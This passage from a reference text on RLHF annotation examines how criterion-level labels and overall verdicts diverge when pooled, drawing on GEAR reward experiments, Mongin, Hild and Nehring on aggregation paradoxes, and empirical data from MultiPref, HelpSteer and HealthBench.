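Lv and colleagues trained two models with each kind of reward, three times each, and tested them on HealthBench, on the writing benchmark WritingBench and on the legal benchmark PLawBench. These are the average scores out of 100:

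| Model trained | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strict gate throws away valid credit whenever a judge wrongly fails the parent criterion. The choice of links also matters. With Qwen2.5 on HealthBench, randomly rewiring the links gave a score of 55.8, compared with 56.7 for the flat sum and 62.9 for GEAR.

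Lv and colleagues tested a simpler alternative that wrote the condition into the wording of each child criterion and then used a flat sum. Averaged over both models, it scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original flat sum and 73.3 for GEAR, so it achieved a little over half of GEAR's improvement. A developer could give annotators criteria reworded in this way without changing how the scores are combined.

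GEAR almost eliminated unjustified credit, but it also suppressed credit that responses had earned. In 300 human-labelled cases, child criteria kept about 65% of their score under GEAR when the dependency was satisfied, compared with 23% under hard gating. GEAR can only reduce a child criterion's score, so it can't represent criteria that substitute for each other.

In these experiments, models gave all the scores used for training and for the main results. Qwen3-8B drew the links and scored the responses during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the finished models. The gains were similar with other graders. People had a smaller role that included checking 180 of the links, 91.7% of which they judged valid. They also compared 250 pairs of responses and preferred the GEAR-trained model in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. These results are good evidence that dependence between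 criteria matters for training. But none of the experiments pooled scores from several annotators, and the adjustment creates a new problem when scores are pooled.

### Adjusting before or after averaging

Suppose two annotators score a response on a strong prerequisite and its child. Annotator 1 gives the prerequisite 0.9 and the child 0.1, and annotator 2 gives the prerequisite 0.1 and the child 0.9. If the developer adjusts each annotator's scores before averaging, the child gets 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.092 from annotator 1 and 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252 from annotator 2, for an average of 0.172. If the developer averages before adjusting, both criteria score 0.5 and the child gets 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.300.

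The annotators share the same weights and retention factor, but GEAR multiplies scores together, so averaging the scores before combining them no longer gives the same result as averaging afterward. For one parent and one child, the difference is (1 − λ) times the covariance between the two scores, which here is 0.8 × (−0.16) = −0.128. Neither annotator thinks the response is likely to meet both criteria, but the averages give each criterion an even chance of being met. The same thing happened with the two investors who each expected to lose money.

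Averaging first can reverse a preference that both annotators share. Call the response above A, and let the parent and child have equal weights of 1. Annotator 1's adjusted total for A is 0.9 + 0.092 = 0.992, and annotator 2's is 0.1 + 0.252 = 0.352. Suppose annotator 1 scores response B as (1, 0) and annotator 2 scores it as (0.4, 0), for totals of 1 and 0.4. Both annotators prefer B, but if the developer averages first, A gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and B gets 0.7.

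A developer can prevent this by adjusting each annotator's scores before averaging them. That requires each annotator to score both the parent and the child, so it won't work if one panel judges accuracy and another judges the use of evidence.

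## Why unanimity on a single criterion can mislead

If every annotator agrees that a response is accurate, it seems safe to record it as accurate and worry only about how to combine accuracy with the other criteria. But a whole panel can agree on one criterion and be wrong, even when their answers contain enough information to show the mistake. And a criterion such as "helpful" can hide the same conflicts of belief and value as an overall verdict. (The labelling examples and calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

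### Two draws from an urn

Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer, who sees neither ball, asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even. All three know the proportions and the procedure.

Here is what happens if both people draw a white ball:

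1. The first person has seen one white ball. The total is even only if the other ball is white too, which has a probability of 10%, so this person answers "odd".
2. The second person reasons in the same way and also answers "odd".
3. The observer knows that anyone with a black ball would have answered "even", because the other ball would then have a 90% chance of being black as well. An answer of "odd" therefore means a white ball.
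4. Two answers of "odd" mean two white balls. The observer should be certain that the total is even, although both people think this unlikely.

Averaging the two people's probabilities would give 10% to something that has certainly happened. Geometric pooling would also give 10% if they reported only on "even" and "odd". It would give the right answer if they reported a probability for each combination of balls, because it gives zero probability to any combination that either person can rule out.

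Both people think "odd" is more likely, and if each would rather win a bet than lose it, both would bet on "odd", so their agreement isn't spurious. Even the restricted Pareto principle based on agreed rankings would require the observer to make the same bet and lose, which is why Mongin rejects it.

He identifies three conditions under which this kind of reversal is likely:

- People have different private information, and have adjusted their probabilities to fit it.
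- The observer can't see that information, but can infer something about it from their answers.
- People don't tell each other their adjusted probabilities.

If the two people heard each other's answers, each would infer that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would switch to "even". Exchanging these new answers would change nothing, and the observer could safely accept them. Mongin suspects that no fixed number of exchanges is enough in every case. He relates this to the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their later probabilities are common knowledge, those later probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

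Ordinary labelling mostly meets the last two conditions, since annotators work separately and the developer sees little besides their labels. It meets the first less often, because annotators who read the same response share much of the same information. The first condition can still hold when one annotator looks up a claim that another takes on trust, or when a developer divides a long response among several people.

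### Half a response each

Suppose the criterion is "no more than one serious error", and two annotators each check a different half of a long medical report. Each half has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the other, and never contains more than one. Each annotator finds an error and thinks the other half has a 90% chance of being clean, so both answer "yes". But the report has two serious errors and should fail.

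We learn less from the labels here than from the answers about the urn. An annotator who finds no error will also answer "yes", because the other half can contain at most one error. Both annotators therefore pass every report, so they always agree. Adding annotators makes this worse if each checks a smaller share of a longer report. If five annotators each checked one of five parts, and each part had the same error rate as before, all five would still pass every report, but about 8% of the reports would have at least two serious errors.

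Asking annotators for the probability that the response passes would help. If each annotator had read a different part of the report, one who found an error would answer 90%, and one who found none would answer 100%. Two answers of 90% would then mean two errors, so the developer should fail the response, even though the average of 90% would pass it comfortably. But the developer has to know how the annotators arrived at their numbers. Two annotators who had both read the whole report might also answer 90% because they had found one serious error and thought a second flaw was probably too minor to count, and in that case 90% might be about right.

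A stated reason, such as "one serious error, in the dosage table", distinguishes the two cases. Better still, the developer could ask each annotator to list the errors they found, then combine the lists, remove duplicates and count the rest. Nobody would then have to guess about the half the annotators hadn't read.

The reasons behind an agreement can also cast doubt on it when no one has private information. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, notes that people in the urn example share their initial beliefs and then receive private signals, and describes experts who instead start with different beliefs. A buyer is considering an antique that would gain them 100 in either of two good states and lose them 200 in a bad one. If every expert is certain of the same good state, the buyer trusts them. If some are certain of one good state and the rest are certain of the other, they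 all still recommend buying, but some of them must be wrong about the state, so the buyer may reasonably decline.

Two annotators could likewise both mark a quotation as genuine when one is certain it comes from a speech and the other is certain it comes from a letter. A careful developer would check the quotation despite their agreement. Yang adds that unanimity is more persuasive when there are good reasons to trust the panel as a whole.

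### Criteria with their own hidden reasons

The urn and medical report examples involve only questions of fact, but many criteria mix facts with values. If the annotators in the piano case had answered the question "Is this advice helpful?", both would have said yes, for the same conflicting reasons as before. "Harmful" similarly combines how likely someone is to act on a response with how bad the result would be.

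Annotators who all call a response helpful may agree only on the word, because each may be judging a different quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

A natural solution is to accept the Pareto principle only for outcomes, once nobody is uncertain about what will happen. This is the view of the "ex post school", a group of welfare economists Mongin discusses. A developer who followed it would ask annotators to rate outcomes, pool those ratings, and combine the result with the developer's own probabilities. This avoids the problem in the urn example, but Mongin complains that the school offers little guidance on where the observer's probabilities should come from, beyond using all relevant information. That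 information can include people's preferences between uncertain options. In the urn example, the observer could work out the colours of the balls from the bets each person preferred.

Mongin also reports a criticism he finds powerful, made by John Broome and by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. They argue that no outcome is final, because each becomes an uncertain prospect when described in more detail. Agreement about an outcome can therefore be spurious in the same way as agreement about advice.

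Hild (2001) states the problem formally in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, using the example of directors deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. A coarse model records only how much each director likes the idea. A finer model distinguishes owning the factory when the euro rises against the dollar from owning it when the euro doesn't, and records each director's beliefs about the exchange rate. A still finer model adds how far the rate moves. Each director's overall opinion of the factory is the same in every model, but the group's choice may change from one model to another.

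### A choice that keeps flipping

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to spend a gap year. One response recommends travelling, and another recommends volunteering near home. Two annotators rate how good each plan would be for the student, and both give travelling 0.8 and volunteering 0.6.

The developer then asks for more detail about travelling. Annotator 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that the student will travel with others, and values this at 1 and travelling alone at 0. Annotator 2 thinks the chance is 20%, and values travelling alone at 1 and travelling with others at 0. Both still rate travelling at 0.8. But if the developer averages their beliefs and values separately, the probability of travelling with others is 0.5 and both kinds of travel have a value of 0.5, so travelling scores only 0.5.

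Next, the developer asks about volunteering. Annotator 1 thinks a busy placement is 75% likely, and values a busy one at 0.8 and a quiet one at 0. Annotator 2 thinks a busy placement is 25% likely, and values a busy one at 0 and a quiet one at 0.8. Each still rates volunteering at 0.6, but its pooled score falls to 0.4.

| Description | Travelling | Volunteering | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
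| Neither plan broken down | 0.8 | 0.6 | Travelling |
| Travelling broken down | 0.5 | 0.6 | Volunteering |
| Both plans broken down | 0.5 | 0.4 | Travelling |

The group reverses its preference twice, although neither annotator's preference changes. In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) call this "flipping" and warn that it may continue as a group adds more information. In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild finds that almost every rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs is unstable in this way, including every Pareto optimal one. If the rule also compares two options without regard to others, the reversals can go on forever.

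Levi's test, which checks whether people would still agree if they used each other's probabilities, also depends on the level of description. The preference for travelling passes the test before the developer breaks down either plan, because there are no probabilities to exchange. It fails once the developer breaks down travelling, because annotator 1 would rate travelling at 0.2 with annotator 2's probabilities. Hild shows that a rule for group choice based on all these exchanges can also flip indefinitely, and that making it stable requires returning to pooling people's actual evaluations.

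Averaging the annotators' finished scores would give 0.8 and 0.6 at every level of detail. This is an advantage of overall verdicts over separate criteria, but a developer who relies on overall verdicts will never learn that the annotators like travelling for opposite reasons. Knowing this makes the first reversal seem defensible. The second suggests that the developer stopped adding detail too early, but there may be no final level of detail.

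In practice, some levels of detail matter more than others, because breaking down an outcome can change its averaged score only if the annotators disagree about both the probabilities and the values involved. A developer can reasonably stop when further questions no longer reveal disagreement about both, though a different question might still reveal one and change the score.

### What finer criteria buy

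Mongin compares the features of his bridge to what the economist Kelvin Lancaster called "characteristics". Lancaster suggested that consumers care about the features of goods rather than the goods themselves. Mongin sees breaking a preference down by features as one step towards finding the reasons behind it. A rubric breaks a preference down in the same way, by criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing "high quality" with narrower criteria such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", and giving annotators concrete examples.

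Narrow criteria can end the regress for the labels. In the fever case, an annotator can check whether a response lists the warning signs that should prompt a visit to the doctor without predicting anything or taking a position on what matters. But someone still has to decide how much the list should count. That depends on how likely parents are to read it, how often it would prevent a missed infection or cause a needless trip, and how bad each of those would be. Choosing a weight therefore requires the predictions and value judgments that the labels avoid, and people can agree on a weight for conflicting reasons too. Narrow criteria are still worthwhile because a developer can examine and debate one set of weights more easily than thousands of private judgments.

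A long list of features may still miss much of what drives people's ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Language models and other automated tools described each prompt by 16 types of harmful action, 7 types of harmful effect and 39 categories of human values. A statistical model based on prompt features explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings.

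This figure understates what finer criteria could do, because features of a prompt can't explain why two people rate the same prompt differently, and the statistical model used the same weights for every annotator. But Li and colleagues found that the influence of some features varied slightly with annotators' backgrounds and values. Breaking "harmful" into 62 parts therefore doesn't remove disagreement about how much each part matters.

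Having annotators label all 62 features would also be expensive, because the project would have needed 930,000 labels on top of its 15,000 ratings. Longer rubrics make pooling harder too, as seen with the quotas for rubrics that require every criterion. Each new criterion also needs a check that annotators understand it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people and statistically comparing groups of annotators, as part of a programme that would roughly double the cost of annotation.

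### Annotators without settled reasons

Mongin's argument is about reflective people who can explain their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always fit this description. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion and answered anyway. If annotators do this, they may agree without having any reasons, shared or conflicting.

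In one test, researchers used pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms and judged three pairs to be requests for the same thing in different words. There were 281 cases in which an annotator had rated both prompts in one of these pairs, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, annotators rated the first version 79.6 and the second 64.7. Adding more annotators would not remove a shift like this, because it affects the average as well as individual ratings.

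Ghafouri and colleagues also gave annotators an inconsistency score. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three models agreed. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

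The ratio compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

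To see whether this would change pooled labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of the labels, which is close to the sum of the two counts (28 of 150, or 18.7%). The 11.3% figure is the better estimate of the effect of filtering. Even some of those changes might have occurred if the researchers had dropped half the annotators at random, since many of the prompts were borderline.

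A more serious weakness of the inconsistency score is that it may penalise careful distinctions and reward uniform strictness. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with many different levels of harm, so an annotator who separates mild prompts from serious ones within a theme will have a higher variance than one who gives them all 90. This could explain part of the score's link with harsher ratings, and a developer who filtered on the score might end up with a stricter panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

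The reworded prompts are better evidence that agreement on "harmful" can be shallow. If every annotator calls a request harmful, a developer should want to know whether they would still do so if it were worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget, and that creating pairs of equivalent wordings would mainly take a few hours of skilled writing. These checks can catch annotators whose answers are unstable, but not someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person will give the same answer every time.

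## What annotation data show about criteria and overall verdicts

The theorems show that pooled criteria can overturn a verdict on which every annotator agrees, but they don't show how often this happens. Finding out from real labels means keeping three quantities apart:

- **Verdict disagreement** is the share of items on which annotators reach different overall verdicts.
- **Hidden disagreement** is the share of agreed verdicts beneath which annotators contradict each other on some criterion.
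- **The reversal rate** is the share of agreed verdicts that the pooled criterion labels overturn.

Researchers have measured verdict disagreement many times, but only hidden disagreement and reversals bear on the theorems. No published study appears to have counted reversals in labels of AI responses, though at least one public dataset contains what the count needs. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

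### Datasets with both kinds of label

To count reversals, we need several people to each label the same item on every criterion and give an overall verdict. MultiPref comes closest, with annotators who compare two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also say which is better overall. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four annotators on each pair have a graduate degree in a relevant field, and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers.

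HelpSteer2 (2024) has no separate overall verdict, so its helpfulness score has to serve as one. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), includes overall preferences with written justifications. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which more than 23,000 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two models at once and picked a winner on four criteria and overall. Each participant judged their own conversation, so no two people labelled the same item.

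Medical datasets, by contrast, have labels for individual criteria but lack overall verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels in which physicians marked a criterion as met or not met.

| Dataset | People per item | Criteria | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
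| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Helpfulness has to serve |
| HUMAINE | 1 | Task performance, communication, fluidity, trust and safety | Yes |
| HealthBench physician labels | 2 to 5, usually 2 | 34 medical criteria | No |

### Agreement on each criterion

Labelling by criterion doesn't reliably raise agreement. In HelpSteer2, the initial weighted kappa was 0.47 for correctness, about the same as for helpfulness, but only 0.34 for verbosity, 0.29 for complexity and 0.17 for coherence. After Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and filtered the labels, correctness reached 0.79, while verbosity, complexity and coherence reached only 0.43 to 0.55. The figure for coherence was low partly because nearly every response was coherent, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little.

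The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree on about 35% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

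The physicians therefore don't differ only in strictness, which would rule out reversals. But the 81.8% includes both random slips and real differences of opinion about particular cases, and the analysis can't separate them. Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

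Agreement on every criterion at once is much rarer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses 700 pairs from MultiPref, chosen to include many on which the criteria conflicted. If strength of preference is ignored, all four annotators gave the same answer on all three criteria for only 73 pairs.

### How well criteria predict the verdict

An annotator's own criterion labels predict their overall verdict almost perfectly, but other annotators' labels predict it poorly. Pan and colleagues predicted that an annotator would prefer a response if it was labeled better than the other on at least one criterion and worse on none, then checked these predictions against 2,707 overall verdicts. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when they used the annotator's own labels and 28.8% of the time when they used the average labels of the other three annotators. In a follow-up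 on 2,175 of these verdicts, using one other annotator's labels worked about as badly as using the average, so averaging doesn't explain the higher error rate.

The 28.8% figure combines disagreement about the overall verdict with any differences in criterion labels among annotators who agree on the verdict. It is not a reversal rate, because the other three annotators may have preferred the other response overall, and their criterion labels would then naturally favor it.

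The 0.6% also needs careful interpretation because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects people's ratings of its separate qualities. An annotator who has already decided that response A is better may mark it as more truthful without checking. In MultiPref, when an annotator preferred one response, their ratings on the individual criteria favoured one response without any conflict 93% of the time (3,269 of 3,515 verdicts). This consistency may reflect real differences between responses, since a model that gets its facts right also tends to be more helpful, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

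HelpSteer2 has the same ambiguity. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better models, arguing that once almost every response is coherent, helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. The annotators weren't giving every attribute the same score, because verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. HUMAINE's participants didn't apply their overall verdict to every criterion either. They declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%.

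### Whether annotators weigh criteria differently

The weight annotators give each criterion is visible only when criteria conflict. In the HUMAINE data that Pan and colleagues analysed, when three criteria favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other, participants sided with the three in 96% of cases, excluding overall ties (695 of 723). When two criteria favoured one model, one favoured the other and one was tied, they sided with the two in 87% (1,739 of 2,002). Most of these verdicts therefore match a simple count of criteria, though a halo effect could again be responsible.

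The best evidence that annotators weight criteria differently comes from the 73 MultiPref pairs on which four annotators agreed about every criterion. On 23 of these pairs, they agreed that one response was better on one criterion and worse on another. Annotators preferred opposite responses overall on seven of those 23 pairs and on none of the other 50. If conflict between criteria made no difference, the probability of all seven falling among the 23 would be about 1 in 6,600. In four of the seven, annotators with opposite verdicts had given identical criterion labels, including how strongly they preferred each response.

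People sometimes agree on every criterion and still prefer opposite responses. The natural explanation is that they weight the criteria differently, but conflicting criteria also make the choice close, and the same annotator might choose differently on another day. The seven pairs come from a small sample that Pan and colleagues selected partly for its conflicts, so we can't use them to estimate how common the pattern is.

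A second test suggests that individual priorities are fairly stable. For each of 80 annotators, Pan and colleagues took up to four early pairs on which the person's criteria conflicted and looked for weights that would explain the person's choices. At least one set of positive weights fitted for 78 of the 80, though 14 of these had made no choices that narrowed the weights down. The weights then predicted a preference in 110 later comparisons that the criteria alone had not decided. The annotator had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the weights predicted it correctly in 90 (85%). Showing that priorities differ from person to person would require testing whether annotators' weights predict other people's choices less well than their own.

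Models used in place of annotators can also apply their own weights to criteria. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol simple synthetic tasks with conflicting criteria and no stated weights. The model could have answered that the criteria didn't determine which response was better, but it picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases. When it picked a winner and one response led on more criteria, it always chose that response. In 119 of the 176 cases, it gave no reason for resolving the conflict as it did. A developer who used these verdicts as training labels would be weighting the criteria equally, even though nobody had chosen those weights.

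### Reasons behind the labels

*Diverging Preferences* examined why annotators disagree by sampling disputed pairs and assigning each one or more causes. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting came to 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors to 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes, since the annotators didn't state their reasons. The results still suggest that criterion labels can miss the reasons for a preference, because length and formatting aren't among MultiPref's three criteria.

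Annotators may also be picturing different users. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They cite agreement rates of only about 65% on binary preferences. Two annotators could also agree while picturing different users, and no one could tell from the label.

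Evidence about the reasons behind matching labels is scarcer. Some comes from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied what majority voting removes from this dataset. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts were labelled both "hate speech" and "offensive" but never "normal", so annotators disagreed only about which kind of harm the post contained.

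Majority voting turns each of these disputes into a single label. A model trained on majority labels was 80% accurate on unanimous posts and 58% accurate on disputed ones. Training on the proportions of labels didn't help, and modelling each annotator separately widened the gap, to 83% and 55%. When the majority-trained model confused the two kinds of harm, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model of separate annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed during annotation, for example by using a graduated scale of harm.

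Some of the accuracy gap is unavoidable, because whenever annotators split two to one on a post, one of them has rejected the majority label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with only three annotators per post, a split could also mean that one person misread the post. HateXplain has one label per annotator and no criteria, so majority voting there can override a minority but not a unanimous verdict.

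The highlighted words bear more directly on hidden disagreement. For posts disputed between hate speech and offensiveness, the researchers divided the number of words that both annotators in a pair highlighted by the number that at least one did. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be chance. Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign that people read the same content and apply different thresholds. But annotators who agreed on the label also overlapped no more in the words they highlighted than annotators who disagreed. Highlighting different words doesn't necessarily mean having conflicting reasons, since two people can highlight different insults and object to both.

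HelpSteer3-Preference would allow a better test. A researcher could take the pairs on which all three retained annotators chose the same response and count how often their written justifications contradict each other. The dataset's filtering is less of a problem here because the test examines why people agree.

### Counting reversals in MultiPref

MultiPref has the labels needed to measure both hidden disagreement and reversals:

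1. Keep the pairs on which all four annotators prefer the same response overall.
2. For each pair, check whether any criterion has one annotator favouring response A and another favouring response B. The share of pairs with such a contradiction is the hidden disagreement.
3. Pool the labels on each criterion, once by averaging and once by majority vote, and combine the results using weights chosen in advance. Count a reversal if the total favours the response that all four annotators rejected.

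MultiPref has no official weights, so the researcher should try several sets. For equal weights, the figures from Pan and colleagues put an upper limit on the rate of reversals. Each criterion label runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. An annotator who prefers A, and whose criteria support A without conflict, adds at least 0.5 to A's total. An annotator who prefers A despite a conflict can subtract at most 1.5, by scoring A 0.5 higher on one criterion and 1 lower on each of the others. Three annotators without a conflict can therefore always offset one with a conflict, so a reversal needs at least two annotators whose criteria fail to support their verdict.

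Annotators' criteria conflicted, or were all tied, in 7% of the verdicts that expressed a preference. Even if every affected pair had just two such verdicts, they could affect at most 14% of the unanimous pairs. If they occurred independently, about 2.7% of the unanimous pairs would have two or more. The true reversal rate is probably lower, because most conflicts won't be large enough to cause a reversal. This estimate assumes that the 7% also holds for unanimous pairs, and it leaves out the few annotators whose criteria flatly contradicted their own verdict. Unequal weights could allow more reversals.

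Pooling votes on each criterion by majority could also erase a unanimous preference without reversing it. If two annotators prefer A only for its helpfulness and the other two only for its truthfulness, neither criterion has a majority for A. The researcher should count these cases separately from reversals.

Several things could distort the results:

- **Noise** creates false reversals. Harm ratings can swing widely when someone merely rewords a prompt, so some annotators should label the same pairs twice, and a reversal should count only if it appears both times.
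- **Halo effects** hide real reversals by making criterion labels copy the verdict. To check for this, a researcher could collect criterion labels and verdicts in separate sessions and see whether the reversal rate rises.
- **Small panels** make unanimity look more common than it is. If 80% of people preferred A, four annotators would all choose it 41% of the time.

Using a model to supply extra criterion labels would be risky. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol the pairs on which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model found no conflict in 16 of its 45 valid answers.

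Sample size should be less of a problem. If 2,000 of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs were unanimous and none of those were reversed, the true reversal rate would probably be below 0.15%.

Multimodal RewardBench offers a simpler check because it already uses a pooled criterion to decide which response is better. If most of the three annotators judge one response correct and most judge the other incorrect, Yasunaga and colleagues treat the first as better, even if most annotators preferred the second. At least one annotator must belong to both majorities, so this rule can overturn a unanimous preference only if that annotator preferred a response they considered incorrect to one they considered correct. The individual labels would show whether this happened.

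Neither dataset tests long checklists, where reversals should be most common. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has the most promising labels for testing them. Three senior physicians, who couldn't see each other's answers, judged every criterion for 159 responses. A researcher could apply a pass rule, such as "meets every essential criterion", to each physician's labels and to the majority labels, then count the responses that pass on the majority labels but on no single physician's labels. This wouldn't require overall verdicts from the physicians. With at most 159 cases the estimate would be rough, but it could distinguish a rate near zero from the 42% that the earlier model of independent labels gave for a ten-item checklist.

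## When annotators' unanimity should bind the designer

A developer who counted reversals would still have to decide what to do about each one. Nehring's theorems show that pooled criteria can conflict with unanimous verdicts, but not which should give way. His own answer depends on whom the decision is for. People who decide for themselves should get what they unanimously want, while people who decide on behalf of others may have to accept a result that none of them would have chosen. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

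### Deciding for oneself

The two investors in the earlier example each put the project's chance of success at 9%, which is too low to invest, but averaging their estimates for each of the two events gives a 25% chance.

Nehring assumes that the investors know each other's estimates and have nothing left to discuss. They can both work out the pooled figure, and they both reject it. Anyone who invests their money anyway is telling them that they ought to hold beliefs they don't hold. Nehring regards this as paternalism and describes two defences against it:

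- The **pluralist defence** is that reasonable people can start from different assumptions and reach different probabilities. Their disagreement doesn't show that either of them is irrational, so it gives a paternalist nothing to correct.
- The **liberal defence** allows that someone may well have made a mistake, but holds that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

He calls cases like this "shared self-interest", and expects most economists to side with the investors.

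The liberal defence gives others a reason to do as the investors wish, which is that the money is theirs. Mongin's argument seems to count against this, because the investors agree for conflicting reasons. But Mongin asks whether a preference gives an outside observer a reason to act, and the investors' ownership is a separate reason. The pluralist defence is weaker on its own, because showing that both investors may be rational doesn't oblige anyone else to do as they wish.

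Criteria can still matter in a group like this, because well-supported reasons may justify following a minority when members disagree about the outcome. If everyone agrees, nobody needs that justification. Nehring therefore suggests that such a group could use something like the maxmin rule, which gives reasons but never overturns a unanimous verdict.

### Deciding for someone else

Now suppose the two investors are trustees of a fund for a child who will inherit it. Their estimates are the same as before, but they have no legitimate stake in the result, so their wishes carry no weight of their own and their judgments serve only as information. Nehring calls this "shared responsibility".

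The trustees' shared verdict might still be useful evidence. If every member of a group accepts a judgment, perhaps the group should accept it too. Nehring rejects this principle when the evidence on each criterion is independent of the evidence on the others and people base their verdicts only on the criteria. The verdicts then add no information beyond the criterion judgments. They depend on which criterion judgments the same person happens to hold, and that shouldn't affect the group's conclusion.

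An overall verdict can lose much of the information in the criterion labels. Suppose a response must meet three criteria and has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. Three annotators label every criterion, and each label is right 80% of the time. Two annotators mark each criterion as met, but a different annotator dissents each time, so all three fail the response. A developer who saw only these verdicts would estimate about a 2% chance that the response meets all three criteria. The criterion labels raise that chance to 51%, because a criterion with two votes out of three has a 0.8 probability of being met, and 0.8³ is 0.512.

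However, the developer shouldn't automatically pass the response. If each label were right only 70% of the time, the chance would be 34%. Even at 51%, a developer worried about unsafe responses would want to fail it. The labels justify a probability, but the developer still has to decide how high it must be to pass the response.

The argument also assumes that the two events are independent and that people are fully rational. Nehring notes that the events would not be independent if one trustee knew, as they might, that similar projects have usually failed. In labelling, halo effects would break the independence condition. He also concedes that if people aren't fully rational, the pattern of a person's judgments may reveal how far to trust them.

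Neither defence of unanimity works well for trustees. The liberal defence fails because trustees aren't free to make mistakes with the child's money. The pluralist defence fails because each trustee can accept 25%, the group's estimate from an impartial standpoint, as the basis for a joint decision while still believing 9%.

### A puzzle about responsible groups

Nehring admits that this leads to something close to a paradox. If only one of the two people is a trustee and the other is an onlooker, the trustee should act on their own best estimate, 9%, and decline the investment. But if the onlooker becomes a second trustee, the two should invest, even though neither has learned anything.

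Nehring rejects the objection that the single trustee should have taken the onlooker's estimate into account. The pair will have onlookers too, he argues, and it isn't clear whose beliefs an impartial trustee would have to include. He concludes that a group with a shared responsibility must have a kind of agency that doesn't reduce to that of its members.

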